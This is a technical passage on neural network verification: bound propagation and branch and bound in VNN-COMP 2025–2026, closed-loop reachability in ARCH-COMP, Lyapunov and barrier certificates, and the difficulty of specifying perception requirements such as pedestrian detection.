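y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)x,

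which is never more than 0.5 + |0.5 − α| on the interval. If α is 0 or 1, the limit is 1, no better than the interval method. If α is 0.5, the limit is 0.5, as good as the triangle.

The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to adjusting these slopes, which the tool does with gradient methods. Every permitted slope gives a valid limit, even though gradient descent itself cannot prove anything about the worst input. If the search for a good α gets stuck, the limit will be looser than necessary but still true.

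In a real network, the tool starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with the appropriate line until it has a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of this function over a box is easy to find by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its highest. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

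If the limit is not good enough, the tool uses branch and bound. In the example, it can split the problem into two cases, depending on whether the first neuron is active. If the neuron is active, h₁ = x, and a slope of 1 for the line below h₂ gives y ≤ x − x = 0. If it is inactive, h₁ = 0, and a slope of 0 gives y ≤ 0. In both cases y is below 0.25, so a single split proves the property and finds the exact answer.

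Splits are harder to handle in deep networks because a condition such as "this neuron in the fourth layer is active" usually describes an irregular region of inputs rather than a box. The "beta" part of alpha-beta-CROWN accounts for the split by adding a multiple of its condition to the linear limit. Any non-negative multiple gives a valid result, so the tool can adjust the multiple in the same way as the slopes.

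A GPU can process tens of thousands of these cases at once, according to Li and colleagues. This helps a great deal, but the number of cases can double with each two-way split. Fifteen successive splits can produce 32,768 cases, about as many as the GPU can process at once, and 40 can produce about a trillion. In practice, most branches end early because their bounds are already tight enough, so the total work depends on how many do not.

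How well a verifier scales also depends on what it splits. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives only 32 boxes, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger networks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds a technique from logic solvers: when it rules out a combination of neuron states, it records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

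Fink and colleagues give a similar history. Methods that pass sets through the layers become too imprecise on large networks, and methods that solve the whole optimisation problem exactly become too slow. The best tools now build on combinations of the two.

### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP shows how much these combinations have improved. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each test, or instance, consists of one network, one property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours.

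In 2025 seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks and nine others that fewer teams had voted to include. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, in the smallest network encoding a 3-SAT puzzle, to 138 million in the image classifier VGG-16. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, running on GPUs. The same approach won again in 2026, when the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

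| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Wrong in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 559 | 2 |

The table covers the regular track and leaves out five tools that entered only in 2026. Results from the two years are not directly comparable because the benchmarks changed. The wrong answers include false proofs and faulty counterexamples.

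SuperSimple, which is not in the table, roughly shows how much branching helps. It uses gradient descent and bound propagation but never splits a problem. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85% as many as alpha-beta-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. It also ran without a GPU, so branching probably does not account for the entire difference. Counterexamples often take little computation to find, and most of the effort in modern verification goes into the proofs.

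SobolBox skips that effort. It samples a network's outputs, searches for the highest and lowest, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 they contributed to 55 wrong answers under the strict rule for accepting other tools' counterexamples, and to 437 when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences between computers.

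Sound algorithms can also give wrong answers if the software has bugs. Agate, a new tool in 2026, gave 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them. Even alpha-beta-CROWN got one instance wrong in its own team's benchmark of hidden counterexamples.

False proofs can be difficult to detect, because often nobody knows the right answer. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of two small vision transformers (image networks with an architecture like that of large language models). No other tool proved more than 123. This could be a real advance, but ACT solved only 49 of the 200 instances in another image benchmark, CIFAR-100, and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer benchmark is also a poor test of soundness, because its designers had removed the pictures for which they could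 find counterexamples. It would be unwise to rely on ACT's result without an independent check.

One solution is to require the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents such a checker and a proof that it is sound. For each case in which a verifier rules out a counterexample, the checker needs a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the linear inequalities by these numbers and adds them up. If the result is impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1, the inequalities have no solution, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. The VNN-COMP organisers hope to require such proofs eventually, but they still did not in 2026.

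### Size and difficulty

The benchmarks do not become steadily harder as the networks get bigger. The next table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's 2026 results on some of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
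| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, the largest network in the table, has no undecided instances, while one of the smallest has the most. This is partly because the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude the easy cases by design. The properties also differ. Some VGG-16 instances allow changes to only a single pixel. VGG-16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs, far more than the tens of thousands that Fink and colleagues give as the state of the art, but such a small change to the input presumably leaves nearly all of them stable.

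A benchmark called Relusplitter supports this interpretation. It rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the network harder to verify. The time a proof takes therefore depends on how training happened to arrange the weights, as well as on what the network does. Conversely, five tools solved every instance involving a set of specially structured networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

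No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties for the traffic-sign networks, but alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so at most nine could have been true. These networks lack proofs mainly because they are not robust. More generally, over a third of the instances that alpha-beta-CROWN solved in 2026 were false, and a better verifier would not have changed that. The other nine traffic-sign properties may be hard to settle because the networks use a function that jumps between −1 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient provides very little information for methods that rely on it.

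The competition also includes a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used type of network that finds objects in pictures. This version replaces most of the original with a much smaller network and reduces the input to 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, a tiny fraction of what an ordinary photograph contains. For each square of a 13 by 13 grid, the detector proposes five boxes that might contain an object. The property to verify is that, after any small change to the picture, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

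Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 YOLO instances in 2026 and left the other six undecided. This is impressive for a network with such a complicated output, but it is still far from verifying a car's vision system. For instance, the property allows the detector to shift the bounding box slightly, which might matter a great deal to the software that plans the car's path.

Image benchmarks often cover very small changes too. The transformer properties allow each colour value to change by one step on a scale of 255. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances in MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, but these cover camera movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera moves farther than that whenever the robot moves. Larger movements would make more neurons unstable, and the number of cases to check could grow exponentially.

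### Whether verifiers are catching up

The best reply to the scaling argument is that verification has become much faster. Reluplex needed hours or days to verify properties of networks with 300 neurons. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances for the aircraft networks within a limit of 116 seconds each, and alpha-beta-CROWN often took about two seconds. Both faster hardware and better algorithms contributed to this. The alpha-beta-CROWN team reported in 2025 that a new way of discarding parts of a problem had cut the running time for some stability proofs by more than half.

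It is less clear that verifiers are catching up with the networks in use. VGG-16 entered the competition in 2022 and was still its largest network in 2026, although tools have become better at verifying it. Over the same period, companies have started to put vision-language models in vehicles, and these models commonly have billions of parameters. Waymo prefers a few large models, so verifiers are unlikely to be closing the gap there.

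Larger networks can also undo some of the benefit of better tools. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that a researcher had trained to be easy to verify. On one task, a wider network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of test pictures classified correctly with a proof of robustness fell from 66% to 60%. The share on which alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On another task, with larger changes to the pictures, the wider network made almost no difference to the timeouts. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy would probably choose the wider network in both cases.

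Another way to scale is to accept something weaker than a proof. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, has a mode that handles larger networks by sampling, but this mode offers only a probabilistic guarantee. That may be enough for many purposes, but not for an engineer who needs to rule out a rare failure completely.

AI has started to help with writing verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in 2026. It solved only 56 fewer instances than alpha-beta-CROWN, the product of years of research, and gave no wrong answers. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, solved less than half as many instances as Vibecheck and gave 58 wrong answers.

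Vibecheck mostly combines previously published techniques, although its developers think its GPU solver for branch and bound may be new. So far, AI seems to have made good verifiers much easier to build without greatly extending what they can verify. The 2026 competition report does not mention comparable help from AI-written mathematics. A new theorem could not remove the worst case unless it showed that all NP problems are easy, but it could identify structure in trained networks that verifiers could exploit.

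The scaling explanation is much stronger for some networks than for others. Alpha-beta-CROWN failed to solve 209 of the 3,373 instances in 2026, and 207 of those involved networks that process or generate images. It solved every instance for the aircraft networks, for a 203,000-parameter network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and for two sets of small controllers with certificate functions. A shortage of computing power is therefore a good explanation for why nobody has verified a robotaxi's perception system, but it doesn't explain well why a controller that reads a few sensors and sets a couple of valves would go unverified.

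## Explanation two: feedback makes verification harder

Many control theorists would attribute the difficulty to the feedback loop rather than the network. A controller with a few hundred neurons is small by VNN-COMP standards, and a verifier can often prove or disprove a property of its outputs in seconds. But a proof about single outputs may be of very little use in predicting how the plant will behave over time, as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks showed.

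Suppose x is the level of liquid in a tank, measured from the desired level, and u is the amount that a pump adds or removes at each step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ

An engineer might require the network always to push the level in the right direction, so that u is negative whenever x is positive and vice versa. A network that computes u = −2.5x meets this requirement for every input. In the loop, however, xₜ₊₁ = −1.5xₜ, so each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the tank eventually overflows even though the open-loop proof is correct.

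### How errors compound

Closed-loop tools usually rely on reachability analysis. A tool starts from a set of possible states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for that number of steps. Exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the tool uses over-approximations, and each one becomes the starting point for the next.

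Consider a better network for the tank, one that computes u = −0.5x. If the level starts between −1 and 1, the true range halves at every step. A tool that describes each quantity by an interval computes a wider range. The network's input lies between −1 and 1 and its output between −0.5 and 0.5, so adding the two intervals gives a range from −1.5 to 1.5 for the next level. The upper end would require x = 1 and u = 0.5, which cannot happen, because the network outputs −0.5 when x is 1. The calculation does not account for how u depends on x, and it repeats this error at every step.

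| Step | True largest deviation | Limit computed with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |

The limits on u were exact for each range of x. All the error came from the way the tool combined the network with the plant, so a better network verifier would not have reduced it.

Plants with several state variables add another source of error. If the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains the result is about 1.4 times as wide. After eight such steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide as the true set.

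### Sets that keep the link

Closed-loop tools avoid much of this error by using sets that record how quantities depend on each other. A zonotope expresses every quantity in terms of shared variables ε₁, ε₂, …, each between −1 and 1:

x = c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₘgₘ

Here c is the centre of the set and the vectors g determine its shape. In the tank example, x = ε and u = −0.5ε, so the next level is 0.5ε. The result is exact because x and u contain the same ε and partly cancel.

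Weighted sums never cost a zonotope any precision, but the ReLU does. A real network could compute −0.5x with two neurons, as −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x). If x lies between −r and r, the usual zonotope method replaces ReLU(x) with x/2 + r/4 + (r/4)ε′, where the new variable ε′ covers the uncertainty about the kink. Doing the same for the other neuron gives

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ − (r/8)ε′ + (r/8)ε″,

which is never more than 0.75r. The computed range therefore shrinks by a quarter at each step, while the true range shrinks by half. After ten steps the limit is 0.056. This is still 58 times the true value, so the relative error has compounded just as fast as it did with intervals. The difference is that the loop now shrinks the set faster than the error expands it, and a limit of 0.056 is good enough for most purposes. Feedback can therefore help a verifier as well as hinder it. A good controller pulls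 nearby states together, and the computed sets shrink too if the tool keeps the link.

Star sets use the same kind of formula but also allow linear constraints on the variables, so a tool can cut a set exactly where a ReLU switches. For the tank, one star would cover x ≥ 0 and another x ≤ 0. The network is linear on each, so both results are exact. However, at every step, each neuron that cuts a set can double the number of stars.

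Taylor models handle the plant's own nonlinearity by describing the state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the error. For an angle x of at most 0.5 radians, for example, sin x equals x − x³/6 to within 0.0003. The polynomial preserves the state's dependence on the starting state, but the error interval does not, so it can compound like the intervals in the table.

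All these methods are more precise on smaller sets, so a tool that fails can split the starting set and try again. This works best in low dimensions, as does input splitting in open-loop tools.

### The 2025 closed-loop competition

VNN-COMP has a closed-loop counterpart in ARCH-COMP, a series of friendly competitions. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which five tools attempted 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a version of zonotopes whose variables can be multiplied together, and NNV uses star sets. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but for the network CROWN-Reach uses bound propagation and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. The fifth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes (shapes with flat sides).

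The cruise-control benchmark shows what a closed-loop proof contains. One car follows another. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons and receives the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. Every 0.1 seconds it outputs a desired acceleration a_c. Each car's actual acceleration a follows the desired one with a short lag:

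da/dt = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²

where v is the car's speed and the last term represents air drag. At the start, the lead car is 90 to 110 metres along the road and travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The following car is at 10 to 11 metres and travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car then brakes, with a_c = −2. For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must satisfy

D ≥ 10 + 1.4v,

where v is now the speed of the following car. All five tools proved this, in times from under 0.1 seconds to 27 seconds.

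This proof covers 50 successive decisions and rules out a network that speeds up recklessly, but the requirement is undemanding. The benchmark's equations imply that a car that ignored the one ahead and held its speed would also pass. In the worst case, it would be about 67 metres behind the lead car after five seconds, when the formula would require only 52. The lead car would still be doing about 23 m/s, so the proof ends well before the most dangerous part of the braking.

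Other benchmarks were much harder for the tools. The next table gives the time in seconds for each proof. It leaves out immrax, which solved a different version of the problem.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Car steering to a target ("unicycle") | 4 | 500 | 8 | 10 | 16 | undecided |
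| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 30 | 3,485 | undecided | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | undecided | – | undecided | undecided |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | smaller start only | undecided | – | undecided |

The quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, must climb about a metre and hold its height within a five-second window. CORA took 30 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could not decide the question for the full starting set, and succeeded only when each starting range was a hundredth as wide. Six state variables have such a range, so that proof covers a trillionth of the original volume. The network was the same each time, so these differences come from how the tools handle sets.

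No tool proved or disproved the requirement in the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches another spacecraft. The plant is linear, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The spacecraft can also start very close to the limit. In the least favourable corner of the starting set, its speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% would make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities.

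In the cart-pole benchmark, a moving cart balances a pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the pole must be almost perfectly still between the eighth and tenth seconds, so a tool has to follow the loop through 500 decisions. CORA did this in 241 seconds for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each dimension, which is under 3% of the original volume.

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 problems, because some have several controllers or scenarios. Together, the tools that used the standard version of the loop proved 14, refuted seven and left only docking and cart-pole undecided. Five of the refuted problems were among the eight scenarios for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The tools proved the other three scenarios, but only for a fixed rule about how sharply the pilot responds to each advisory. As with the traffic-sign networks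 in VNN-COMP, some closed-loop proofs are missing because the controller does not work.

Even so, the gap between open-loop and closed-loop verification is wide. None of the competition's networks has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, while open-loop tools have proved properties of the far larger VGG-16. Progress is slow. The 2025 round reused the 2024 benchmarks, and the returning tools solved only one more problem than the year before. The networks also all receive exact information about the state. Verifying a camera-based car this way would first require equations for how the image changes as the car moves.

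### Which version of the loop?

A closed-loop proof depends on how the tool models the connection between the controller and the plant. In the single-pendulum benchmark, a pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second to one second after the start. Four tools proved this for a network that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output until the next reading. The fifth tool, immrax, modeled a network that updates its output continuously. The requirement is false for that model, because a pendulum that starts in the upper corner of the starting set is still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second.

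Another version treats the plant's own motion as a series of steps. The simplest way to do this, forward Euler integration, assumes that each quantity keeps changing at its current rate until the next step. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) converted nine of the competition's systems this way. The pendulum failed again, as did two controllers for a cart on a spring, although four or more tools had proved the original requirements for both controllers.

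The conversion itself may have caused the cart's failures. Without friction, a cart on a spring swings equally far each time. With the half-second steps that Akinwande and colleagues list, forward Euler integration enlarges the swings by about 12% per step, so they triple after ten steps.

None of these tools made a mistake, since each checked a slightly different version of the problem. For a controller that runs on a digital computer, the most realistic version is the one that reads the state at intervals and holds its output between readings. But for a system this close to its limits, the result depends on the version, and an engineer who saw only the word "verified" could not tell which one the tool had used.

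### Proofs without a time limit

All these proofs cover a few seconds, or 40 seconds for docking, while a distillation tower runs for months. Adding more steps is impractical because the errors can grow with each one.

A certificate function V must decrease at every step. Verifying this means checking one step from every possible state instead of a long chain of steps, so no error carries over from one step to the next.

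Li and colleagues show how to put this argument into a form that alpha-beta-CROWN can check. Let g(x) be the state one step after x, and let B be a box around the desired state. The user chooses a threshold ρ and a small positive number κ. The tool then has to prove that, for every x in B, either

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

The guarantee covers only states in the box where V is below ρ. From any such state, V falls by at least the fraction κ and the next state is still in the box. Since V is still below ρ, the same reasoning applies at every later step. This type of certificate is called a Lyapunov function.

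The condition is hardest to verify near the desired state. V is zero at that state and cannot fall any further, so even a slightly loose bound makes the condition look false nearby. Tools avoid this problem by allowing a tiny tolerance or leaving out a small region around the state. The proof may then establish only that the plant gets very close to the desired state, not that it settles there exactly.

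If the aim is only to avoid danger, a barrier function is enough. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and the tool proves that, throughout that region,

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. The function h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the plant never crosses the edge. (Barrier functions can also serve as filters that correct a controller's actions during operation.)

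Both kinds of certificate require someone to find a suitable function, and there is no general recipe for doing this for nonlinear plants. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the loop is unsafe. Researchers therefore often train a second network to act as V or h. In a common procedure, a verifier searches for states that violate the condition, the training program adds them to its data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none. Li and colleagues warn that this can require carefully designed starting values and can still produce networks that are hard to verify.

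VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduce in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, makes use of proofs that control engineers already have. It starts from a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the safe actions in each state. For a car approaching an obstacle, for instance, the envelope might allow acceleration only if the car could still stop in time after one more control period. If A is the acceleration, b the braking rate, T the length of the period and v the speed, the distance to the obstacle must be at least

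vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the period, and the last is its stopping distance afterwards. A theorem prover can establish, in a single proof, that any controller that obeys the envelope is always safe. The remaining step is to prove that the network always chooses an action the envelope permits. This is an open-loop question, so the tools from the previous section apply, although conditions with squared terms need an extra program to break them into linear pieces. Teuber and colleagues proved unlimited-time safety for some scenarios in vertical collision avoidance and mapped out the counterexamples in others.

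VerSAILLE is probably the best answer to the claim that feedback makes verification intractable, because it removes the loop from the computation. But it needs an envelope that an expert has already worked out. Such envelopes are well understood for braking cars. They are less likely to exist for tasks that engineers gave to a network because conventional control had not solved them, such as controlling the two valves at ENEOS.

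### Training controllers that are easier to verify

A developer can also change the network to make it easier to verify. The competition's navigation benchmark tests this idea with a simulated robot that has six seconds to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark includes two controllers for this task with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, each training update used a set of nearby states instead of a single state, which penalised networks whose outputs varied a lot within the set.

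| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 seconds | 2 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 129 seconds | 21 seconds |
| JuliaReach | undecided | 5 seconds |
| NNV | undecided | 405 seconds |

CORA's proof was over 200 times faster for the second controller than for the first, a bigger improvement than most new algorithms bring. The two networks are the same size, so the difference seems to come from how strongly each responds to small changes in its input, because a strong response makes the computed set spread.

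Li and colleagues describe a related technique, certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds as a training target. The bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust the weights to improve them. For a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, certified training produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

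It is unclear how much such training reduces performance in practice. The competition report does not compare how well the two navigation controllers drive, but the image classifiers in VNN-COMP showed that accuracy and ease of verification can conflict. Training for verifiability also has to happen before deployment, so a company with a working controller would have to retrain it and repeat its trials to get a proof that nobody may have asked for.

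### Faster tools in 2026

The most direct reply to the control theorists is that closed-loop tools can use the techniques that made open-loop tools fast. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's tool, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear term in the plant's equations between linear bounds, much as bound propagation does with a ReLU, so the plant becomes part of the network. CLIPPER can then join all the time steps into one computation and bound the final state directly in terms of the starting state. This preserves dependencies between time steps that a step-by-step calculation would lose, and most of the work can run on a GPU.

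Branch and bound also works differently in a feedback loop, where CLIPPER can split the possible states halfway through the time period, in addition to the inputs and the neurons. In two tests that allowed 96 pieces, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting the starting set alone.

On 12 problems from the competition, all converted to discrete time steps, CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements and CORA proved five. CLIPPER took half a second on the cruise-control problem, compared with CORA's 60 seconds, but CORA was faster on the problem of steering a car to its target (13 seconds against 79) and on both navigation problems. CLIPPER is a useful advance, but neither tool decided the quadrotor or docking problems. CLIPPER stores the set of possible states at each step as an axis-aligned box, so it probably loses precision whenever the plant's dynamics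 rotate that set.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which reduces the number of steps over which errors build up. FABRIC calculates forwards from the starting states for most of the period and backwards from the end for the rest. To show that the plant avoids danger, it computes a set containing every state from which the plant might reach danger in the last few steps, and checks that the forward sets do not overlap it. To show that the plant reaches a goal, it computes a set of states from which the plant is certain to get there, and checks that the last forward set lies inside it.

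The benefit depends on the plant. For the steered car with a 1,000-neuron controller, the forward method alone took 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC proved both properties in a total of 793 seconds, using 47 forward steps and three backward steps. For the cart on a spring, where the forward method needed only two or three seconds, FABRIC was several times slower. It also took about twice as long as the forward method to check both properties of a rotating rigid body with six state variables.

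The rigid body provides some of the best evidence for the control theorists' explanation. Akinwande and colleagues tried controllers with three layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons each. The forward method took 6,980, 5,823 and 7,223 seconds respectively, so quadrupling the number of neurons made almost no difference. Yet the analysis took around two hours to cover one simulated second, or ten control steps. Most of that time must have gone into analysing the plant and its interaction with the controller.

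### Groups of vehicles and errors in the plant model

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. Each vehicle adds state variables, so verifying a whole platoon at once soon becomes impractical. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle its own certificate instead. They trained controllers and certificates for one leading vehicle and three followers, and propose reusing the results for other platoons with the same structure.

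The certificates allow for the fact that one vehicle's error can disturb its neighbours. With two vehicles, the conditions might be

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + 1.1V₂
dV₂/dt ≤ 1.1V₁ − 2V₂

Each vehicle reduces its own error at a rate of 2 and picks up the other's at a rate of 1.1. The system's eigenvalues, −0.9 and −3.1, are both negative, so the errors decay to zero.

Zhou and colleagues say that certificates can carry over from a small system to a larger one without a new proof. However, their theorem requires each vehicle in the new system to match a different vehicle in the verified one, so as stated it covers only systems of the same size or smaller. For example, if every vehicle in a line affects the ones directly ahead and behind at a rate of 1.1, the largest eigenvalue rises as the line gets longer. It is negative for six vehicles but positive for seven, so the proof fails. If each vehicle responded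 only to the one in front, the length would not matter. Reusing certificates could save a great deal of work, but somebody still has to check how errors travel along the longer line.

The same work also deals with a problem that affects every proof in this section: the equations are never exactly right. Zhou and colleagues verify a neural network model of the vehicles that moves in discrete steps, and they want the result to hold for the continuous system that the model imitates. They therefore require V to fall faster than would otherwise be necessary, by a margin of

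e = ½T(L_V L_x + L_dV)M + L_V ε̂.

The first part covers the error from using steps of length T. It depends on how fast the state can change (M) and on how sharply V, the plant's motion and the rate of change of V can vary from one state to another (L_V, L_x and L_dV). The second part covers the difference between the learned model and the original equations, and ε̂ is the largest error the researchers measured. For example, with T = 0.1, L_V = 2, L_x = 1, L_dV = 4, M = 1 and ε̂ = 0.05, the margin is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

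A margin like this is a sensible way to include model error in a proof, but it makes the condition impossible to meet near the target. When every vehicle is exactly where it should be, V is zero and cannot fall, let alone by an extra 0.4 per second. A less accurate model makes the region without a guarantee larger.

The value of ε̂ is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues measure it on a grid of sample points, so they could miss a larger error between them, the same objection that verification researchers make to testing. They also compare the learned model with textbook equations, not with real vehicles. Even with better verification algorithms, engineers would have to estimate ε̂ for a real plant from measurements, and do so again after modifications such as those at Yokkaichi.

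## Explanation three: the requirements are hard to write

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs that every verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Better algorithms help only once someone has supplied all three. For components that interpret images, Seshia and colleagues consider the property hard to write, and perhaps impossible. An engineer who wanted to verify a robotaxi's pedestrian detector would not know which property to specify, even with a tool that could check any property of any network and plant in a second.

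The history of VNN-COMP partly supports this view. Tools have become far faster since 2017, but most 2026 image benchmarks still concerned small changes to a single picture. If computing time had been the only obstacle, researchers would probably have moved on to more useful properties as the tools improved.

### What is a pedestrian?

Engineers tend to use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write down the rule. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with the word "pedestrian", which a dictionary defines as "a person going on foot". Taken literally, this excludes somebody in a wheelchair, so "person" may be closer to what the engineers mean. But a verifier can't use either word as a requirement, because it works with an array of numbers, one or three for each pixel.

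Another approach is to define a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this a grounding problem, because each part needs to be defined in terms of pixels, and a leg is no easier to define than a pedestrian.

If somebody found an exact rule for which pixel patterns show a pedestrian, the car could run that rule instead of the network. Some requirements avoid this problem. For example, it is easy to check that a list is in alphabetical order without knowing how the program sorted it. For pedestrians, there seems to be no way to check the answer except to look at the picture. The white paper adds that the difficulty is not exclusive to machine learning. A detector that engineers wrote by hand would be just as hard to specify.

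Developers have one description of what they want, their collection of labelled images. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes this training data as an implicit specification that is not mathematically precise. The white paper goes further and treats the dataset as part of the system's specification, which must therefore be correct, complete and representative. This is good engineering practice, but it leaves little for formal verification to prove, because a computer can run the network on every labelled image and count the mistakes. A proof would be valuable for images that nobody collected, but those images have no labels to define the correct output.

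The environment is also hard to specify. Older verification projects, such as those on device drivers, let an unknown environment do anything within broad limits. Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to produce too many false alarms in rush-hour traffic. If the cars nearby may do anything at all, one of them can always swerve into the robotaxi, and the verifier will report a collision that no controller could have prevented. An engineer who rules out such behaviour has to decide how much to rule out, and the proof then covers only the behaviour that remains.

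### Why researchers settled on local robustness

Local robustness avoids these difficulties because it doesn't require defining anything in the picture. Cordeiro and colleagues trace interest in it to the discovery that changes too small to see could alter a network's classification of an image. The problem was real and, unlike "detect every pedestrian", already had a formula. Small input regions are also easier to verify.

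As a result, researchers knew a great deal about how networks behave on inputs close to particular images. In 2020, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues wrote in *CAMUS* that "formally verifying perception remains uncharted", and attributed this largely to a lack of relevant properties to verify.

The usual robustness formula does not include the correct label, so a network that labels every picture "empty road" satisfies it at every input and for every size of change. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from pictures that the network classifies correctly, but doing so helps only near labelled pictures. If the network mistakes a pedestrian in dark clothing for a shadow, a robustness proof at that picture shows that the network will make the same mistake on slightly altered versions of it.

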